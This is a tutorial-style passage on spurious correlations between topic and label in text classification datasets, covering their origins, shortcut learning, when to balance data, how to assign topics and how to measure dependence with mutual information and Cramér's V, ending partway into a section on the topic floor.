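# Removing Spurious Correlations Between Topic and Label in Text Datasets Through Balanced Augmentation

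## How topic and label become correlated, and why classifiers learn it

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam, abusive or harmless. Developers build one by training a model on texts that people have already labelled. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. If most of the abusive texts in the training data are about football, the model can score well by recognising football. A link like this, which holds in the training data but need not hold where people use the classifier, is called a spurious correlation. Balanced augmentation is one way to remove it. Developers generate or rewrite texts until every topic has the same mix of labels, so the topic no longer helps predict the label.

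The label, Y, is the property the developers want to predict. The topic, T, is what a text is about, when this isn't the property they want to predict. All the texts with the same topic and label form a cell, which many papers call a "group".

### A thousand customer messages

Suppose a company wants to spot angry customers. It has 1,000 messages, half about billing and half about delivery, and its staff have labeled each one angry or calm.

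| | Angry | Calm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Delivery | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Anger and calm are equally common overall, so blind guessing is right half the time. A rule that labels every billing message "angry" and every delivery message "calm" is right for 400 billing messages and 400 delivery messages out of 1,000 in total, or 80%. This is the dataset's topic floor, the accuracy reachable by predicting each topic's most common label. Because the rule uses only the topic, it would label "Thanks, the invoice came through fine" as angry.

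Now suppose the company fixes its invoices and hires a worse courier. In the next 1,000 messages the counts swap, with 100 angry and 400 calm messages about billing, and 400 angry and 100 calm about delivery. The same rule is now right for only 200 messages, or 20%, which is much worse than random guessing. People express anger the same way as before, but now mostly about delivery. This kind of difference between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift. The usual safeguard of testing on a random tenth of the original messages doesn't reveal the problem, because that tenth has roughly the same 80/20 split as the rest.

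In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) define the label as correlated with an attribute A when P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y). Topic meets this condition here, because P(angry | billing) is 0.8 and P(angry) is 0.5. Insults would meet it too, but an anger detector should use them. Whether a correlation is spurious is therefore a judgement about the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious when the feature is irrelevant to the intended task, however strong the correlation, and reserves "shortcut" for a model's actual use of it. If the company wanted to route messages to departments, topic would be relevant to the task, so using it would not be a shortcut.

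### Three origins of the link

A common cause can produce it. Say a software fault charges some customers twice. The double charge makes them write about billing, and it also makes them angry:

topic ← double charge → anger

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch et al., 2021) gives an example from product reviews, where the label is how many readers found a review helpful. If books get more positive reviews than other products, and book buyers are also more likely to vote reviews helpful, then positive tone will predict helpfulness without contributing to it.

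Selection can produce the same link out of data that had none. Imagine an archive of 2,000 messages with 500 in every cell. The billing team saves mostly complaints and the delivery team mostly thank-you notes, so that 80% of the angry billing and calm delivery messages survive, and 20% of the others. That leaves 400, 100, 100 and 400, exactly the table above:

topic → kept in the dataset ← anger

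In an example from Veitch and colleagues, a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict the score.

Or the label may itself produce the feature. A customer who is already furious about a late parcel may start demanding refunds and disputing old charges, and the message ends up being about billing:

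anger → topic

For some emotion datasets, researchers choose the label first and participants then pick a topic to fit it. For ISEAR, a collection of self-reports, researchers named an emotion and asked participants to describe an event that had caused it. Wegge and Klinger (2023), in *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, ran a topic model over the texts and found that death was associated with sadness, exams with joy, and alcohol and animals with disgust.

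All three origins can yield the same four counts, so the table alone cannot show which one produced the correlation. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) simulates the same three origins to compare training methods. They differ in whether the link would break when someone repairs the software fault, when the classifier starts running on all incoming messages instead of the archived ones, or when customers change how they complain. A properly random sample would fix the selection problem, but it would not remove a correlation caused by double charges, which really do make people angry about bills.

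### Keyword sampling

In text datasets, the most important practical cause is how developers select examples. What they want to detect is often rare, so they use search terms to find it. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 tweets would contain about 10 to 300 abusive ones, and annotators would spend nearly all their time on harmless tweets. Searching for words that tend to accompany abuse saves much of that time, but the search terms then determine the topics of the collected tweets.

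The dataset that Wiegand and colleagues examined most closely, published by Waseem and Hovy in 2016, has 16,165 tweets, 35% of them abusive. Many of the tweets discuss women in sport, particularly whether women should commentate on football, a subject that attracts a lot of sexism. The words most strongly associated with abuse in this dataset include "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". In a Twitter dataset collected almost at random, the corresponding words are insults and swear words.

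Wiegand and colleagues then trained a classifier on the football-heavy data and ran it on 500 new, randomly chosen tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% as abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were.

They also deleted 25 topic words, 0.2% of the vocabulary, from the dataset and retrained the classifier. Its F1 score (which combines the share of flagged texts that are abusive with the share of abusive texts that are flagged) fell from 80.5 to 74.7. That is a notable drop for so few words, and it probably understates how much the classifier relies on topic, because other topic words remain. The classifier could also be learning a few people's habits, since a single account wrote 99% of the racist tweets in this dataset and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones.

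Wiegand and colleagues compared datasets that differed in both sampling method and text source, so sampling may not explain all of the differences they found. *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Razo and Kübler, 2020) compared sampling methods within each source. On Wikipedia discussion pages, F1 for the abusive class was 65.6 with near-random sampling and 52.0 with topic sampling; on Civil Comments, a commenting platform, it was 33.7 and 28.9. Topic sampling made abuse harder to detect, but the source of the text had a larger effect. This makes any ranking of datasets by sampling method less reliable, but it doesn't affect the football result, which comes from a direct test of one classifier.

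Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, note that most hate-speech datasets begin with a keyword search. They filled each of 333 sentence templates with seven different groups and compared the scores that several detectors gave to the otherwise identical sentences. Every detector, including Meta's Llama Guard 3, scored sentences higher when they mentioned gay people, Black people or Muslims and lower when they mentioned women or disabled people. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 handled this better than the smaller one. The experiment shows that the group mentioned affects the score, but it does not trace the effect to how the training data was collected.

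The damage also varies a lot between datasets. Wegge and Klinger trained emotion classifiers with one topic left out and compared F1 on the familiar topics with F1 on the missing one. F1 dropped from 68 to 59 on ISEAR, by four or five points on two other collections of self-reports, and by one point on fairy tales and on a set of tweets sampled by hashtag. A small drop is only mildly reassuring, because a new topic removes the usual cue but doesn't test what happens when the association is reversed and the cue points to the wrong label.

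### Why ordinary training picks up topic

Angry messages do contain anger. Why doesn't the classifier just use that?

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It chooses the classifier f with the lowest average loss over all n training examples:

$$L(f) = \frac{\ell_1(f) + \ell_2(f) + \dots + \ell_n(f)}{n}$$

Here L(f) is the average loss, and ℓ_i(f) is the penalty on the i-th message, which grows as the classifier assigns less probability to the correct label. The formula does not distinguish between a right answer based on tone and one based on topic. Every message counts equally, and 800 of the 1,000 fit the topic rule.

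Suppose the wording of a message (insults, sarcasm, capital letters) points to the correct label 70% of the time, and that its errors are unrelated to topic. Topic is right and wording wrong in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of messages, and the opposite happens in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. The most accurate classifier therefore follows topic whenever the two disagree. It gets 80% on the training data and 20% after the swap, the same as a classifier that uses topic alone.

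A more accurate wording signal reduces a classifier's reliance on topic but doesn't eliminate it. If wording is right 90% of the time, the best classifier follows wording whenever the two conflict. Using topic as well still improves its probabilities, lowering the average log-loss from 0.33 to 0.25. After the swap, that classifier's loss rises to 0.58, while the loss of one that used only wording would stay at 0.33.

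Classifiers can learn a shortcut even when it adds no information, as topic would if the wording always settled the label. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with artificial data. Each example had 300 numbers: one always equal to the label, one shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large, and 298 of pure noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples got every one of them right, but it scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

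Many different weightings classify the training examples perfectly, and gradient descent drifts towards the one that keeps every example clear of the decision boundary with the smallest weights. This favours the shortcut, which is ten times as large as the true feature, so a weight of 0.1 on it moves the output as far as a weight of 1 on the true feature. The shortcut gets a tenth of the examples wrong, and the model corrects those by fitting their noise. In the company's data, the equivalent would be to learn "billing means angry" and memorise the 200 exceptions, perhaps by a customer's name or an order number.

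In text, repeating a signal across several words has a similar effect to making one feature larger. A billing message may contain "invoice", "charge", "account", "payment" and "refund", but express anger only through a sarcastic "brilliant". In a linear model that adds up word weights, shifting the score by a given amount takes a weight vector only 1/√k as long if the shift is spread evenly over k words instead of coming from one, so with nine topic words the vector is a third as long.

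*Topics to Avoid* (Kumar, Wintner and colleagues, 2019) shows how many words can carry a topic. The researchers trained a classifier to guess which of ten native languages the writer of an English Reddit post spoke. It was right 52.5% of the time on posts like its training data, which included Europe-related forums, and 25.7% of the time on posts from unrelated forums. The words most typical of Finnish speakers included "finland", "helsinki", "sauna" and "nokia". Masking the 20 most typical words for each language in the test posts cut accuracy on posts like the training data to 32.8%, and masking 200 cut it to 28.5%. Most of the drop came from the top 20 words, but the others also contributed.

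Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the input. Repeating a feature is one way to make it more available. In their synthetic data, neural networks could favour a highly available feature over a more predictive one, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed little of this bias, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues. The results probably differ because Hermann and colleagues' synthetic data had no noise features that a linear model could use to memorise the exceptions. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the label grows.

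Most of that evidence comes from artificial data and images. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tests much the same idea in language models, that a model's use of a feature depends on how easily it can extract the feature after pretraining and on the evidence in the task's own training data. For *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023), Chew, Lin and colleagues filtered Amazon reviews so that "movie" appeared only in negative ones and "book" only in positive ones, then trained the language model RoBERTa on the result. Before this training, the nearest neighbours of "movie" in the model's internal representation were words like "film" and "music". Afterwards they were words like "disappointing" and "flawed", so the model now represented a neutral topic word much as it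 represents a complaint.

The shortcut is not inevitable. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models prompts containing 16 examples, with positive film reviews under one label and negative restaurant reviews under the other. The models mostly classified positive restaurant reviews by sentiment. With toxic comments, they showed no clear preference between toxicity and competing features such as the group mentioned. Prompting leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so the result reflects what the model already favours and provides little evidence about training on a thousand messages in which topic and label are correlated.

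Ravuru and Srivastava tested trained classifiers by removing surface patterns, such as negation words, from texts and checking whether the predictions changed. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the language model BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns they tested and RoBERTa on six, after training on the same data. On sentiment classification, they found patterns that correlated with the label but no evidence that the classifier used any of them.

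## Deciding whether the label should be independent of topic

Before generating any texts to balance its 1,000 messages, the company should check that it wants a classifier that ignores topic. A correlation between topic and label isn't enough reason to balance the data, because the classifier may not use it. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied a debiasing method to patterns that correlated with sentiment but that their classifier didn't use, the method didn't help. And sometimes a classifier should use topic.

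### Changing only the topic

Topic is irrelevant to a label for whether a customer is angry. The message "This is the third time I've asked about my refund, and I'm sick of it" is just as angry if "refund" is replaced with "parcel".

Suppose the company wants to detect urgent messages instead. "My insulin hasn't arrived" is urgent, but "My poster hasn't arrived" can wait. The messages differ only in topic, so topic is legitimate evidence for the label. To balance this dataset, the company would have to invent urgent messages about posters and relaxed ones about insulin until both products had the same mix of labels, which would teach the classifier to ignore useful evidence. Similarly, classifiers that predict how a person appraised an event lose accuracy when researchers remove topic information.

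A third message, "Still waiting to hear back about my invoice," could be angry or calm. While the software fault keeps charging people twice, 80% of billing messages are angry, so "angry" is the better guess. Swapping "invoice" for "parcel" wouldn't change this customer's mood, but the topic still indicates the base rate of anger among such messages. That rate will change when someone fixes the fault. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, compare this to medical diagnosis. A doctor with a positive test result should also consider how common the disease is among similar patients, because a rare disease can remain unlikely even after a good test comes back positive.

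A practitioner can sort out most cases with two checks:

1. Rewrite about fifty texts so that only the topic changes, and have people label the new versions without seeing the originals. If the correct label often changes, topic is evidence and should stay.
2. If the label rarely changes, ask whether each topic will have the same mix of labels where the classifier runs. If the mix could change a lot, balance. If it will stay the same, topic is a useful base rate and balancing will cost accuracy.

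*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives a formal version of the first check. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that a text's label would change if someone replaced the feature with something else that fits the context. For the sentiment of a film review, the director's name has a low probability of necessity and "not" has a high one. The answer can vary from text to text, so the check needs a sample of texts rather than a single example. For instance, replacing "Titanic" usually doesn't change a review's sentiment, but it can in a review that calls some other film as good as *Titanic*.

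Joshi and colleagues also tested the effect of removing a feature that the task needs. They trained RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which the feature was independent of the label, and then gradually erased the feature from the model's internal representation. Erasing a "!!" they had added to some sentences barely affected accuracy, but erasing the word overlap between the two sentences cut accuracy sharply on the hardest cell. Word overlap often misleads these models, but they still need it to compare the sentences.

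People find this judgement fairly easy for single words. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, call a word's correlation with the label genuine if, all else being equal, the word should help determine the label. Their two annotators agreed on 96% of words and differed mainly over slang and abbreviations. Topics can be harder to judge; Veitch and colleagues say that whether it is reasonable to use a film's genre to predict a review's sentiment depends on the application.

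Some features fall between irrelevant and decisive. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, use the example of a film review that contains "8/10". The rating helps if the rest of the review is ambiguous but misleads if the rest is clearly hostile. They estimate the feature's true effect on the label and train the classifier to match it. Complete independence is the special case in which the target effect is zero.

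### What "spurious" means

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link between the two variables. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found very few machine-learning papers that rely on this definition. Researchers instead object to correlations that are irrelevant to the task, that fail on new data, that a person wouldn't use, or that cause social harm. A correlation can be spurious by one of these definitions and not by another. For example, the brightness of the night predicts the tides because both follow the moon. That correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable and useful. A company may also reject a cue that improves accuracy because using it would be unfair to some customers.

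The strictest definition comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in tasks that require understanding language, no single feature should carry any information about the label. With two labels, this means that

$$P(Y = y \mid x_i) = 0.5$$

for every feature x_i, such as the presence of a particular word. Even "amazing" breaks this rule in film reviews, because most reviews that contain it are positive. A competent reader knows that the word can be sarcastic or negated, and so wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately, exploiting "amazing" is useful. Their rule is meant for building machines that understand how language expresses sentiment, and for testing whether they do.

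They model biased data collection as rejection. Suppose that whoever collects the data throws out texts that have a certain feature and one of the two labels, with probability r. Among the remaining texts with that feature, the share with the other label rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r). An r of 0.75 gives a share of 0.8, so the company's billing messages look as if someone had started with equal numbers and thrown out three in four of the calm ones. Collecting more messages in the same way doesn't bring the share back to 0.5. It only makes the deviation easier to detect, as their test statistic shows:

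$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}$$

Here p̂ is the observed share and n is the number of texts with the feature. For the 500 billing messages, z is 13.4, far beyond what chance would produce. But "furious" would also get a high score in any realistic collection of angry messages, so the test would flag both features and the company needs another way to choose between them.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse, neither of which implies the other. A feature may be uninformative about the label when taken alone, or the label may be invariant to the feature, meaning that changing the feature doesn't change the correct label.

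His example uses a simple grammar to generate reviews of pizza and sushi. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each make up (1 + α)/4 of the data, and the other two combinations each make up (1 − α)/4. The company's table has the same form, with α = 0.6. After the invoices improve and the courier gets worse, α is −0.6. Balancing sets α to zero. In this grammar, changing "pizza" to "sushi" never changes a review's sentiment, so the label is invariant to the food, even though the food predicts the sentiment whenever α isn't zero.

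A word can also affect the label without predicting it on its own. Suppose equal numbers of reviews say that the food "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing". Neither the negation nor the adjective alone predicts the sentiment, so both satisfy Gardner and colleagues' rule, but changing either one flips the label.

Eisenstein recommends focusing on features that predict the label but could be changed without changing it, such as "invoice", but not "furious", for an anger detector. These correlations are also the most likely to break, because how often people write about a topic varies between datasets much more than what words mean. Reviewers in another dataset might dislike pizza, for example, but they are much less likely to use "amazing" as an insult. Statistics computed from the dataset can't determine which features qualify, so someone who knows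 the task has to decide.

### The argument that balancing cannot win

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, start from Gardner and colleagues' rule and argue that following it leads nowhere good. Their first step uses a training set of four texts:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

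Every word appears once with each label, so single words are balanced. A model can still get all four examples right by memorising pairs of words. It would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it could only guess at "good" alone. Balancing single words therefore leaves misleading correlations in their combinations. The same problem occurs with longer phrases, and with sarcasm, which can reverse the meaning of a whole passage.

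Balancing the combinations too would leave nothing to learn, because in this dataset they alone determine the label. It would mean adding pairs such as "very good" labelled negative and "not good" labelled positive. In general, if developers balance every combination of features up to the length of the longest text, each complete text is equally likely to carry either label.

Some intermediate amount of balancing might remove every spurious correlation and still keep enough signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave that possibility open but doubt that such balancing is desirable. Texts leave a lot unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model without them would have nothing to fall back on when context is missing.

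Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest three alternatives. One is to add more training texts with negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor, so that models learn when a default doesn't apply. Another is to let models decline to answer or ask for more information. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier a sentence whose writer says that, "to my great surprise", a film differed from what they expected. The classifier labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, although the sentence doesn't show whether the surprise was pleasant. A system that could abstain would pass such a sentence, or the company's ambiguous invoice message, to a person.

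Schwartz and Stanovsky's last suggestion is to stop training on large labelled datasets where possible, and instead give a pretrained model a few examples or none. Some evidence for this comes from the GPT-3 models that mostly followed sentiment when the labels on their 16 examples matched both the sentiment and the type of review. But as Schwartz and Stanovsky note, a model can also pick up spurious correlations in pretraining.

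Schwartz and Stanovsky object to trying to remove all spurious correlations, but the company wants to remove only the one between topic and label, so that its model still works when people start complaining about different things. It can make anger equally common in both topics without making "furious" uninformative or giving the same message both labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky say that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation. They also make an exception for social biases, where they don't want models to have any default assumption. Eisenstein likewise treats data augmentation as a way to enforce a chosen invariance against known shifts without a complete causal model of language.

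Making a label equally common across topics can still leave it correlated with topic within smaller groups of messages. For example, anger could be equally common in both of a company's message topics overall, while most long billing messages are angry and most short ones are calm. A classifier could then use topic together with length to predict anger.

### What independence costs

In the earlier case, wording predicts the label correctly 70% of the time, so a classifier trained on the original messages relies on topic, while one trained on balanced messages uses only the wording.

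| | Old base rates | Swapped base rates |
|---|---|---|
| Uses topic | 80% | 20% |
| Ignores topic | 70% | 70% |

If nothing changes after training, a classifier that ignores topic makes 100 more mistakes per 1,000 messages than one that uses it. If the rates swap, it makes 500 fewer. Balancing therefore reduces the expected number of mistakes if the chance of a swap is above one in six. Smaller changes may not justify balancing. The classifier that uses topic is right for every message that fits the old pattern, so it is more accurate as long as more than 70% of messages fit. If that share drifted from 80% to 75%, it would still be five percentage points more accurate.

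How much ignoring topic hurts a classifier also depends on how clear the texts are. If the wording alone predicts the right label 90% of the time, ignoring topic doesn't lower accuracy. It only makes the predicted probabilities less precise, as long as the label rates within each topic stay the same.

In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) measured a similar trade-off in classifiers that detected drug abuse in clinical notes from two hospital collections. Drug abuse appeared in 41.1% of the notes from chronic pain patients and 19.8% of those from intensive care, probably because of how researchers had sampled the notes. The adjusted classifier made a prediction as if the note came from each collection in turn, then averaged the two predictions, weighted by collection size. When Ding and colleagues widened the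 gap between the collections in the test data, the adjustment lowered the area under the precision-recall curve (maximum 1) by 0.01 to 0.02. When they instead made drug abuse much more common in the intensive-care notes, the adjustment raised the area by 0.02 to 0.06.

Veitch and colleagues found the same pattern in product reviews. Classifiers that they penalised for relying on sentiment did somewhat worse on data like the training set but held up better when the correlation between sentiment and label changed.

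The loss in average accuracy can be much larger if developers balance the dataset by discarding texts. On CivilComments, Sun and colleagues used whether a comment concerned a minority group as the attribute and cut every cell to the same size. Accuracy in the worst cell rose from 68.2% to 76.6%, but average accuracy fell from 88.0% to 79.6%. A method that kept all the comments and concentrated training on the worst cell reached 79.7% there and 84.5% on average. Much of the loss therefore probably came from discarding data rather than from ignoring the attribute.

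A company that balances its training data can still use base rates later, if it knows them. Sun and colleagues correct a classifier's probabilities for each cell like this:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y, t \mid x) \propto P_{\text{train}}(y, t \mid x) \times \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y, t)}{P_{\text{train}}(y, t)}$$

Suppose a classifier trained on balanced data gives a billing message a 30% chance of being angry. If 80% of billing messages are currently angry, the corrected probability is (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63%. If only 20% are angry, it is about 10%.

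Sun and colleagues estimate the new rates without labelled messages. They predict the cell of each unlabelled text, average the predictions, and repeat with the updated rates until the rates settle. They tested this on images of digits whose colour correlated with the label, using 21 test sets with different correlations. A classifier trained in the ordinary way got steadily worse as the correlation moved away from its training value, while classifiers that ignored colour performed about the same on every set. The corrected classifier matched those that ignored colour where colour and label were unrelated, and beat them on all the other sets.

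The correction assumes the texts within each cell stay the same and only the sizes of the cells change. It can fail if angry customers start writing differently. It also needs accurate probabilities, but neural networks are often overconfident, so Sun and colleagues first recalibrate theirs on held-out data.

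## Labelling topics and measuring their dependence on the label

Every message in the running example already had a topic, but a real company would usually have to add the topics itself. It would choose a list of topics, assign one to each message, check a sample of the assignments, and count the messages for each combination of topic and label. It could then measure how strongly the label depends on topic, and repeat the measurement later to see whether balancing worked.

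### Choosing the topics

A ranking of the single words that best predict the label can easily miss a topic, because the best predictors are often words that should predict the label. Ravuru and Srivastava tried such a ranking, without using topics, as a baseline on CivilComments. The ten words most strongly associated with toxic comments were all insults, and none referred to any of the eight demographic groups that the dataset's annotators had marked.

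Topics that are too broad hide dependence on the label. Suppose a company's "account" topic contains 100 messages about password resets, 80 of them angry, and 100 about loyalty points, 20 of them angry. The topic looks balanced because it has 100 angry and 100 calm messages overall, but a classifier can still learn to associate passwords with anger.

Very narrow topics leave too few texts in each cell. With 50 topics and two labels, 1,000 messages average ten per cell, and some cells will be nearly empty. DataEval, a toolkit for checking datasets, flags any cell with fewer than five examples. One solution is to record topics at two levels. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) used 25 narrow topics that fit into seven broad ones, so the same annotation can be used for both a coarse table and a fine one.

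The topics also have to be about something other than the label. When Wegge and Klinger grouped the ISEAR self-reports automatically, two of the ten topics they found were "shame" and "fear", which are also emotion labels in that dataset. In a set of tweets, one topic was "swearing". If the company had found a cluster of messages full of insults, balancing it would have meant adding calm messages full of insults, and the classifier would have lost some of its best evidence. Topics like "invoices" and "parcels" are safer because they describe what happened to the customer.

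### Assigning a topic to each text

The easiest source of topics is metadata, such as the department that received a message or the forum where someone posted a comment. But metadata often describes where a text came from better than the text itself. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) took sentences from Wikipedia articles and used the article's category as each sentence's topic. One of the researchers read 750 of these sentences and found that 134 of them (17.9%) gave no usable evidence of their topic. For example, a sentence about where an engineer had studied electronics had the topic "Prisons".

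If there is no useful metadata, a topic model can find groups of similar texts. BERTopic is a popular one, and *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A pretrained language model turns each text into a list of numbers (384 of them by default), so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. The program compresses these lists to fewer dimensions.
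3. A clustering algorithm, usually HDBSCAN, groups texts that lie close together.
4. The program picks out the words that are typical of each cluster, and a person can use them to give it a name.

HDBSCAN leaves some texts unclustered as outliers. In Wegge and Klinger's data, it left out 2,412 of 7,666 texts in ISEAR and 6,457 of 10,339 sentences from fairy tales. A measure that ignores these outliers covers only 38% of the fairy-tale data, so the company should give them their own row in the table or assign them to clusters another way.

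An older method, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words. The user has to choose the number of topics in advance, and the results can differ considerably from one run to the next. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of the harm that QAnon radicalisation does to relationships, ran three methods three times each on 12,747 posts, with 50 topics. Agreement between runs was 0.87 for BERTopic, 0.53 for a method in which GPT-4o mini generated the topics, and 0.14 for LDA, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more overlap than chance. A company can't compare its data before and after balancing if the topics change in between, though stable topics aren't necessarily good ones.

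A language model can also assign topics from a fixed list, which avoids the instability of inventing new ones each time. But even people don't always agree about topics. In *CzechTopic* (2026), a benchmark for finding given topics in historical Czech documents, agreement between human annotators was 0.616, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best language model tested scored below the annotators, though newer models may have closed that gap.

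A sensible approach for the company would be to draft a topic list with BERTopic, have someone who knows the business edit it, and then have a language model apply it to every message.

### Auditing the assignments

To audit the model's labels, two people should label a sample without seeing them. Baek and colleagues did this with 100 of the 16,447 requests for advice in their data. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the seven broad topics, kappa was 0.72 between the two people and 0.61 between the model and each person. On the 25 narrow topics, it was 0.70 between the two people and 0.55 to 0.57 between the model and each person.

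The pattern of errors can be more useful than the overall score because it shows which topics need a clearer description or should be merged. One annotator put 27 requests under creative work and media. The model gave only 14 of them the same label, and put six under "Other" and four under personal decisions. Agreement was also poor on "Other", which isn't surprising because that category has no definition of its own.

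Random errors in assigning topics make topic and label look less dependent than they are. Suppose the company assigns the wrong topic to 18% of the messages in every cell, about the mismatch rate in the Wikipedia audit. The "billing" pile then contains 328 angry billing messages, 82 calm billing messages, 18 angry delivery messages and 72 calm delivery messages. Only 69% of the pile is angry, although 80% of real billing messages are. If the company duplicated calm messages in this pile and angry ones in the other until both were half angry, its table would show no dependence between topic and label, but 71% of the messages that are really about billing would still be angry.

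Errors that depend on the label can instead create a correlation that isn't in the messages. For example, a language model might tend to file vague complaints under "billing" and vague thank-you notes under "delivery". The audit should therefore compare error rates for angry and calm messages.

Researchers can use the human-labelled sample to correct their statistics. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes one method that combines the model's labels with human ones and gives valid estimates even when the model is badly biased. For this method, researchers need to know each text's chance of being picked for human labelling, and that chance can never be close to zero. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists several software packages for such corrections. The corrections improve the estimate of the dependence, but they don't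 correct the topic labels of individual messages, which the company needs to balance its data.

### Measuring the dependence

With the topics in place, the company can build its table of 400, 100, 100 and 400 messages. The most general measure of dependence is mutual information, the average amount that knowing the topic reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(T;Y) = \sum_{t,y} P(t,y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(t,y)}{P(t)\,P(y)}$$

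P(t, y) is the share of all messages in a cell, and P(t)P(y) is the share that the cell would have if topic and label were independent. Each of the two large cells has a share of 0.4 instead of 0.25, and each small one has 0.1. The sum is

$$2 \times 0.4 \times \log_2 1.6 + 2 \times 0.1 \times \log_2 0.4 = 0.278 \text{ bits}$$

If half the messages are labelled angry and half are not, the label has 1 bit of uncertainty. Within a topic where 80% of messages have the same label, 0.722 bits remain, so knowing the topic removes 0.278 bits. Mutual information is the average reduction over all messages. It is zero only if topic and label are independent, and merging topics can never increase it.

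To see which cells cause the dependence, the company can use normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which gives a value for each cell:

$$\text{NPMI}(t,y) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{P(t,y)}{P(t)\,P(y)}}{-\log_2 P(t,y)}$$

Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is 1 if the topic and the label occur only together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never occur together. Angry billing messages score 0.51 and calm billing messages −0.40. Wegge and Klinger used NPMI to find associations between topics and emotions in their datasets, including negative associations such as alcohol with joy and love with fear.

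Cramér's V puts the whole table on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes it easier to compare datasets with different numbers of topics:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,(\min(r,c)-1)}} \qquad \chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

N is the number of texts, r and c are the numbers of topics and labels, O is the observed count in a cell, and E is the count expected if topic and label were independent. In the company's table, every cell has an expected count of 250 and an observed count that differs from it by 150, so χ² is 4 × 150²/250 = 360, and V is √(360/1,000) = 0.6.

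In DataEval, a V above 0.5 counts as strong, 0.3 to 0.5 as moderate, 0.1 to 0.3 as weak, and anything lower as negligible. These bands are conventions. With two equally large topics and two equally common labels, V is the difference between the topics' anger rates, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A weak V of 0.2 would mean that 60% of billing messages and 40% of delivery messages were angry, and a classifier could still exploit that difference.

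Mutual information and V have no sign. When the invoices improve and the courier gets worse, both measures stay exactly the same, even though the topic rule is now mostly wrong. Equal values in old and new data therefore don't show that the relationship has stayed the same, so the company has to look at the cells.

### The topic floor

Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023) developed the remaining measure, the topic floor, in *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*. They designed it for a classifier that distinguishes translated texts from texts originally written in the same language. Translations differ subtly from originals, for example in grammar and word choice. Earlier research had found that a BERT classifier also used place names, since the German texts translated from Spanish mentioned Spain and Barcelona, while the German originals mentioned German places.

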